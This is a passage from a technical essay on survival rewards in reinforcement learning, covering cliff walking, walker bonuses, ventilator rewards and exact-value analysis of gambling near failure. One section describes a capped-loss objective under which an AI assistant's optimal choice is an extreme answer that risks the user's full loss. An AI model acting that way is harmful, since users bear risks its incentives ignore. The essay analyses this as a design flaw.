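which gives 28. As on the narrow beam, exploration accounts for the whole gap.

The agent is much safer one row farther from the edge. Suppose there is a wall behind that row, and the agent steps back whenever a random move takes it to the edge. It then falls only if another bad move follows before it gets back, and the row's value rises to 94. Q-learning gives both rows a value of 100, so its estimates don't favor the safer one.

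Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task shows the same effect with a different reward. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the shortest route. Each step gives a reward of -1. Stepping off the cliff gives -100 and returns the agent to the start, so a fall does not end the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent takes a random action on one step in ten.

Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and occasionally fell because of its random moves. With a 2.5 per cent risk of falling at each step, an agent walking along ten squares of cliff falls about 22 per cent of the time. SARSA, whose targets take exploration into account, learned a longer route further from the cliff. It collected more reward during training, although Q-learning had found the better route for an agent that doesn't explore.

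Each method learned values that suit a different policy, so the result shows no value error. Sutton and Barto point out that both methods would converge to the optimal policy if the agent gradually stopped exploring. This suggests turning off exploration and training to check why an agent keeps falling. If the falls stop, the random moves probably caused them. If the falls continue, the estimates may be wrong, or the state may omit information the agent needs.

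A pure survival reward gives Q-learning no incentive to move towards the edge, since both rows are worth 100. In the cliff task, the penalty of 1 per step gives it one, because the route along the edge is shorter. As in the bonus example, the risk comes from a reward for something other than survival.

### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Designers of walking tasks often reward forward movement and add a constant bonus for staying upright. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested how the size of this bonus affects Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. They trained it with TD3, using ten runs per setting, and evaluated every policy without the bonus to make the scores comparable.

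| Bonus per step | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls forward |
| 1 (the default) | Walks |
| 5 | Balances without stepping forward |

The default scored far higher than the other two. Reda and colleagues explain that without a bonus, a basic walk is too hard to discover, and that a large bonus leads the agent to neglect the rest of the reward.

The behaviour at a bonus of 5 could be correct or mistaken, depending on how safely the robot can walk. Suppose walking earns 2 points per step on top of the bonus b but carries a 1 per cent risk of falling on each step, while standing still earns only b and is safe. The exact values at γ = 0.99 are:

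| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 149 |
| 5 | 500 | 348 |

With these numbers, standing still is the best choice once the bonus exceeds about 2. If the robot could learn to walk without risk, walking would be worth 200 points more than standing whatever the bonus, and an agent that stood still would simply have failed to learn the better behavior.

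Reda and colleagues describe both failures as this kind of trap. Their experiments with a policy that set target angles for the joints instead of forces support the idea. The walker could easily learn to hold one pose and collect the bonus, but training it first from a wider range of starting positions helped it learn a basic walk.

These results show the effect of an incentive, not of overestimation, because Reda and colleagues did not compare value estimates with later returns. A larger bonus also makes all the values larger, which can make learning harder, as Naik and colleagues found when they added constants to rewards. The experiment doesn't separate this difficulty from the incentive to stand still.

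The incentive to prolong an episode can be harmful outside robotics. In *IntelliLung*, the agent gets up to 1 point per hour for keeping a patient's blood acidity, oxygen level and other measurements in safe ranges. On its own, this would reward the agent for keeping patients on the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues therefore subtract 1 point every hour, so this part of the reward is at most zero, and add a reward for days without ventilation.

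The learned values were lower for longer episodes, with a correlation of −0.33. But a reward based only on whether patients died gave almost the same correlation, −0.31, so this is weak evidence that the hourly deduction caused the pattern. Like any negative reward in a task that can end early, the deduction also risks favoring an early end. A patient who dies on the ventilator gets no credit for ventilator-free days, and neither does one who survives after a month on it. If both had the same share of measurements in range, a patient who died early would score higher because the hourly deductions would stop sooner.

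### Training for survival alone

If a task reward distracts an agent from surviving, removing the reward should increase survival. Milosevic and colleagues tested this on a simulated 22-muscle human body learning to walk.

In their version of survival, the walker should stay upright and also keep its speed, the force of its feet on the ground and the strain on its joints within limits. A step that breaks a limit does not stop the simulation, but it multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by a *continuation probability* below 1. Larger violations give lower probabilities. For example, if an action leads to a safe state and would otherwise be worth 100 under a survival reward, a continuation probability of 0.9 reduces its value to 90.

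Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant κ to every reward adds exactly κ times the survival probability to the objective. This probability is the survival mass, except that failure means breaking a limit instead of falling. Their task reward is 1 minus the muscles' effort, so the constant 1 already acts as a survival reward.

The experiment compared two otherwise identical agents. One improved its policy using a critic that estimated the value of the full task reward, and the other using a critic that estimated survival alone. Both critics were trained with each agent, so the survival estimates could be compared with simulated results. The figures are averages over three training runs.

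| Measure | Task reward | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability in simulation | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Critic's estimate of it | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Average violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Steps per episode (maximum 1,000) | 922 | 935 |

Training for survival alone did not increase survival. The difference in survival, 0.008, is smaller than the spread between runs. The task reward dropped and violations increased. The constant in the task reward was apparently enough to make the agent value survival, and limiting effort may also have helped it move within the limits. Milosevic and colleagues treat the result as a check on one body model and don't claim that either agent reached the highest possible survival.

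Violations increase even though the agent is trained only to avoid them, because once a bad stretch has made the continuation probability very small, further violations barely reduce survival but still raise the average violation.

The comparison mainly shows the effect of an incentive, but it also includes a direct check of the critic. On the 100-point scale used here, the critic's estimates were about 9 points too low in both cases. Part of this gap may come from comparing different policies, since the critic's targets used randomly sampled actions and the test runs did not. The estimates show no overestimation on average, but a single average can't show whether the critic overvalued the states just before a serious violation.

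## Which caution or risk-taking near failure is optimal with exact values?

When every value is exact, it can still be optimal for an agent to gamble just before it would fail, or to give up large rewards to keep its distance from danger. Neither behaviour therefore proves an error in the agent's values, even though the first looks like overestimation and the second like excessive pessimism.

### Safe steps and larger gambles

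Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, reduces the problem to a single number S, the distance from a catastrophe. S could be a firm's cash balance. The episode ends when S reaches 0 or less, and that ending has a fixed negative value. A safe action changes S by a known amount. A risky action raises S with probability p and lowers it otherwise. The reward for each step is the change in S, and the discount factor is 0.95.

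In a *growth* setting, both actions raise S on average and the risky one raises it more. In a *decline* setting, both lower it and the risky one lowers it more. Chen solved the Bellman equation numerically for 495 settings, including these two:

| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average change from the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
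| Value of the catastrophe | −100 | −100,000 |
| Optimal choice near the catastrophe | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

Near the catastrophe, the optimal agent avoids gambling in the growth setting and gambles in the decline setting. An agent that considered only the next reward would always gamble in the growth setting and never in the decline setting.

In the growth setting, a loss at S = 1 ends the episode and prevents any later growth. Solving the equation for that state gives a value of about 29 for the safe action and about 3 for the risky one. Thirty safe steps take the agent to S = 31, where one loss can no longer cause a catastrophe, and from there it takes the risky action.

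In the decline setting, the safe action causes the catastrophe immediately from any of the last 16 states, so it is worth −16 + 0.95 × (−100,000) = −95,016. The gamble also ends in catastrophe 60 per cent of the time, but a win usually allows two safe steps before the agent has to gamble again, so the gamble is worth about −87,000 in most of those states. No policy can prevent the catastrophe forever, but discounting reduces the penalty for a later one. In all 69 decline settings that Chen tried, gambling was optimal in the states nearest the catastrophe.

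Exact values can also make an agent look unusually sensitive to losses. Far from the catastrophe in the growth setting, a loss lowers the value of the state 2.23 times as much as a win raises it, although the loss itself is only 1.25 times as large. Chen derives this ratio from how far the value at S falls short of what it would be without any catastrophe. Each win multiplies this shortfall by a factor z, and each loss multiplies it by z^(−r), where r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. The ratio is

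(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where 0.95 · [p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−r)] = 1

In the growth setting, z is about 0.60. Even if wins and losses were equally large, the ratio would be 2.14. A critic's estimates may therefore be correct even if they drop twice as much after losses as they rise after wins.

### What the Q-learning check establishes

Chen also trained a tabular Q-learning agent on both settings, with 1,000 possible states. It ran for 500,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.01 and chose actions at random on half of its steps. The learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.980 in the growth setting and 1.000 in the decline setting. Near the catastrophe, the agent learned to play safe in the growth setting and to gamble in the decline setting.

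The estimates started high in both settings. In the growth setting, they started at 102, the value of collecting 5.1 on every step without ever failing, and no state can be worth more. In the decline setting, they started at −320, although the states nearest the catastrophe are worth about −87,000. At this learning rate, the agent must take a fatal action about 460 times to remove 99 per cent of the starting error in that action's estimate.

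Correlation doesn't show how large the remaining error is. If every estimate were exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. In the decline setting, the exact values range from about −88,000 to about −4,000, so typical errors of 500 points would give a correlation that rounds to 1.000. The check supports Chen's claim that the pattern of choices can be learned, but it can't rule out overestimation near the catastrophe.

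### When losses stop at zero

The gamble in the decline setting pays partly because the agent cannot fail more than once. Falling 49 units below the boundary is hardly worse than falling 15 below it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, build a model around this limit on losses. Their agent has a budget b, which rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. A loss larger than the budget costs the agent only the budget, so it experiences a reward R as

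max(−b, R)

The agent maximises the sum of these capped rewards over a fixed number of rounds, without discounting. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define three kinds of choice, which can overlap:

| Choice | The agent takes the action with | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | The highest expected reward before any cap | Large budget |
| Survival-driven | The highest chance of surviving the next round, or all remaining rounds | Small budget, many rounds left |
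| Risk-seeking | The highest expected reward if losses count as zero | Small budget, few rounds left |

The risk-neutral case is guaranteed once no possible run of losses can use up the budget. The budget this requires shrinks as the end approaches.

A survival-driven choice is guaranteed if the safest action improves the chance of surviving the next round by at least

(ε + v_high − v_low) / v_high

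Here ε is the most expected reward the agent gives up by playing safe, and v_high and v_low are the largest and smallest values of the remaining rounds over all budgets. (The theorem's wording reverses the sign of ε, but its proof uses this version.) If ε is 3, v_high is 100 and v_low is 95, a survival advantage of 8 percentage points is enough. With more rounds left, v_high grows, and a smaller advantage may be enough. A similar condition for long-term survival compares the reward given up with the budget, because a failing agent loses its budget.

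Risk-seeking is guaranteed for small enough budgets if the gamble's advantage, with losses counted as zero, exceeds a limit that depends on the budget and the value of later rounds. On the last round, there is no later value and the limit is b.

In one example, an AI assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. Asking always earns 1. The moderate answer earns 10 with 90 per cent probability and loses 20 otherwise, while the extreme answer earns 10 with 95 per cent probability and loses 100 otherwise. The expected rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the expected rewards become 1, 8 and 9 and the extreme answer is optimal. By the same calculation, the extreme answer stays optimal on the last round for any budget up to 50. When many rounds remain and the budget is low, the optimal assistant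 asks for more detail and builds up its budget slowly.

The person using the assistant may still suffer the full loss of −100. A larger penalty wouldn't discourage the extreme answer, because the cap removes the excess. The assistant's values are exact for the capped objective, so the fault is in that objective. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest giving higher rewards for outcomes that only safer actions can produce. A test with ten randomly generated actions showed the same shift from exploiting the cap in short games to caution in long ones.

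### Two coins and five language models

In another experiment, a player chooses between a silver coin that always pays 1 and a gold coin that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The player starts with 1 and has three rounds. Opening with silver gives an expected final budget of 6.5, while opening with gold gives 6.875, so gold is the optimal first choice even though its average payoff before the cap is zero. With ten rounds, always choosing silver gives 11, while opening with gold gives about 10.

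Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on both games. In the three-round game, the three models designed to reason at length chose gold when told to take their time and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. The researchers present these results as illustrations, without statistical tests.

A correct choice doesn't prove correct values either. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro rightly chose silver, but it calculated gold's expected payoff on the last round as zero. For a player with a budget of 1, the cap raises that payoff to 4.5, so gold is the better choice then.

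### Gambling for survival alone

Both models reward gains rather than survival alone. In the growth setting, the agent gambles once it is far enough from the catastrophe because the risky action earns 5.1 per step instead of 1. Under a pure survival reward, the safe action would have the highest possible value in every state because it never leads to failure. The silver coin would be optimal on every round for the same reason.

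Gambling is still optimal in the decline setting when the reward pays only for survival. In the last 16 states, the safe action fails immediately and is worth 0, while the gamble has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. When the safe action only delays certain failure, gambling can be optimal under a pure survival reward, even without the capped losses of the coin game.

Suppose a robot's battery will last for ten more steps if it waits. It can also jump for a charger, once. The jump succeeds with probability 0.3, after which the robot runs forever, and otherwise the robot falls immediately. With the usual reward of 1 per survived step and γ = 0.99, its options have these values:

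| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Wait until the battery is empty | 9.6 |
| Jump immediately | 30.0 |
| Wait ten steps, then jump | 36.7 |

The optimal robot waits until the last moment and then jumps, taking a 70 per cent risk of falling. This choice is correct because waiting any longer is worth nothing, though someone who saw only the jump might think the robot had overestimated its chances. If the robot could wait forever, waiting would be worth 100 and it should never jump.

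Jumping early can also be correct. Suppose each step of waiting lowers the chance of success by d. Jumping now is better than jumping on the next step if

100p > 1 + 99(p − d), which means d > (1 − p) / 99

At p = 0.3, a drop of just over 0.7 percentage points in the chance of success is enough to make jumping now better than waiting one step. If the chance falls by one point per step, jumping immediately is worth 30, while waiting ten steps and then jumping is worth 27.6. The timing of a gamble is therefore weak evidence of whether the values are accurate, unless one also knows how quickly the alternatives get worse.

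In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) studied a similar choice in biology, calculating the best behaviour for a model animal that only tries to avoid death. At each step it can rest in a refuge, where it is safe from predators but finds no food, or look for food, with a 40 per cent chance of finding some and a small risk of attack. The optimal animal leaves the refuge when its energy reserves are at 19 units or below. It leaves before it is about to starve because several searches in a row may fail. Setting the threshold too low reduces survival much more than setting it too high, so it is safer to take the dangerous option too early than too late.

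Real animals follow such calculations less clearly. A related rule predicts that animals with too little food will prefer variable rewards, but *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* calls the experimental support for it weak.

### Caution without a fixed pattern

When long-term survival is possible, a pure survival objective can favour caution near failure. In *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games*, Guilmant, Luca and colleagues (2026) study an investor who wants only to minimise the probability of eventual ruin. In one example, action A gains 10 or loses 1 with equal probability, and action B gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 1 otherwise. The average gain is 4.5 for A and 0.5 for B. With a fortune of 1, however, choosing A ruins the investor immediately half the time, while always choosing B leads to ruin only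 a third of the time.

Choices that look erratic can also be optimal. Guilmant and colleagues construct a game with two actions in which the only optimal strategy keeps switching between them as the fortune grows, without settling into a repeating pattern. A learned policy that alternates irregularly between neighbouring states might therefore result from the task itself as well as from noise in the estimates.

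Under other assumptions, the optimal choice doesn't vary at all. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, considers an agent whose wealth changes continuously and who wants to delay bankruptcy, with later time discounted. This is a survival reward in continuous time. If an action has mean m and variance v, and δ is the discount rate, following it forever from wealth y is worth

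1 − e^(−λy), where λ = (m + √(m² + 2vδ)) / v

The action with the largest λ is best at every level of wealth. For a given mean, a smaller variance always gives a larger λ, so this agent never benefits from added variance alone, even when its wealth is shrinking. It has no reason to gamble because its wealth moves continuously, so no loss can overshoot zero. In Chen's decline setting, large steps do overshoot zero, and the part of the loss beyond zero adds almost no penalty. When Dutta adds a reward for something besides survival, the best choice usually depends on wealth again.

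### Recomputing the policy from exact values

One can test whether odd behaviour comes from a value error or from the task itself by replacing the learned values with exact ones and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The task, or a simplified version of it, must have few enough states to calculate every value. The transitions, rewards, discount factor and treatment of endings must match those the agent is supposed to learn.

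*Value iteration* calculates the optimal values. It starts with any values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states until the values stop changing. At γ = 0.99, if no value changed by more than 0.001 in the last round, none is more than about 0.1 points from the optimum. Choosing the best action in each state from these values gives a policy free of learning errors.

The comparison has to allow for ties. When the pole is upright, both pushes are worth 100, and an agent that picks the other one hasn't made a mistake. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, therefore counts a choice as correct if it belongs to the set of optimal actions. After 50,000 training episodes on a small grid, the learned policy differed from an optimal one in at most one state per run. Yet the largest value error averaged 0.34, on a task whose starting state was worth 6.38, and the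 errors were concentrated in rarely visited states. Comparing policies alone would have missed those errors, so the test should compare the values as well:

| Behaviour under exact values | Learned values in the relevant states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remains | Accurate | The task rewards the behaviour |
| Remains | Inaccurate | The task rewards it, and the value error doesn't change the choice |
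| Disappears | Inaccurate | A value error causes the behaviour |
| Disappears | Accurate | Exploration or another part of the program causes it |

The robot with the battery has a 30 per cent chance of success whenever it jumps. If it jumps immediately, that suggests a value error, because the exact policy would wait. If it jumps on the last possible step, the exact policy does the same. With exact values, the earlier agent that entered a risky state for a bonus would no longer do so for a bonus of 40, but still would for 60.

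To check whether a value error is the cause, one can correct only the estimates for the actions in question. If the agent then chooses differently, those estimates were responsible. If the agent keeps falling from an edge, exploration may be the cause, as in the cliff-walking task, and one should rule that out first.

A critic can have a small *Bellman error*, the difference between an estimate and its one-step target, while its values are far from exact. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that lowering this error for every state and action does not necessarily lower the value error for any of them. For example, suppose a critic assigns a value of 100 to each of eleven doomed states, which have from ten down to zero survived steps left. Every target except the last is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the Bellman error is zero in ten of the states and averages 9 points over all eleven,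 but the average value error is 95 points.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) trained networks on eight small tasks and used the tasks' exact values to separate the sources of error. Two of the tasks were versions of standard control problems with their continuous states divided into cells. Dividing CartPole's states in the same way would make the test possible there, but a cell can mix recoverable and unrecoverable states, so one should repeat the calculation with smaller cells to check that the exact policy stays the same. If a task is too large for this, restarting the simulator from the state in question can at least show whether the agent's choice earns more than the alternative when the same policy follows both.
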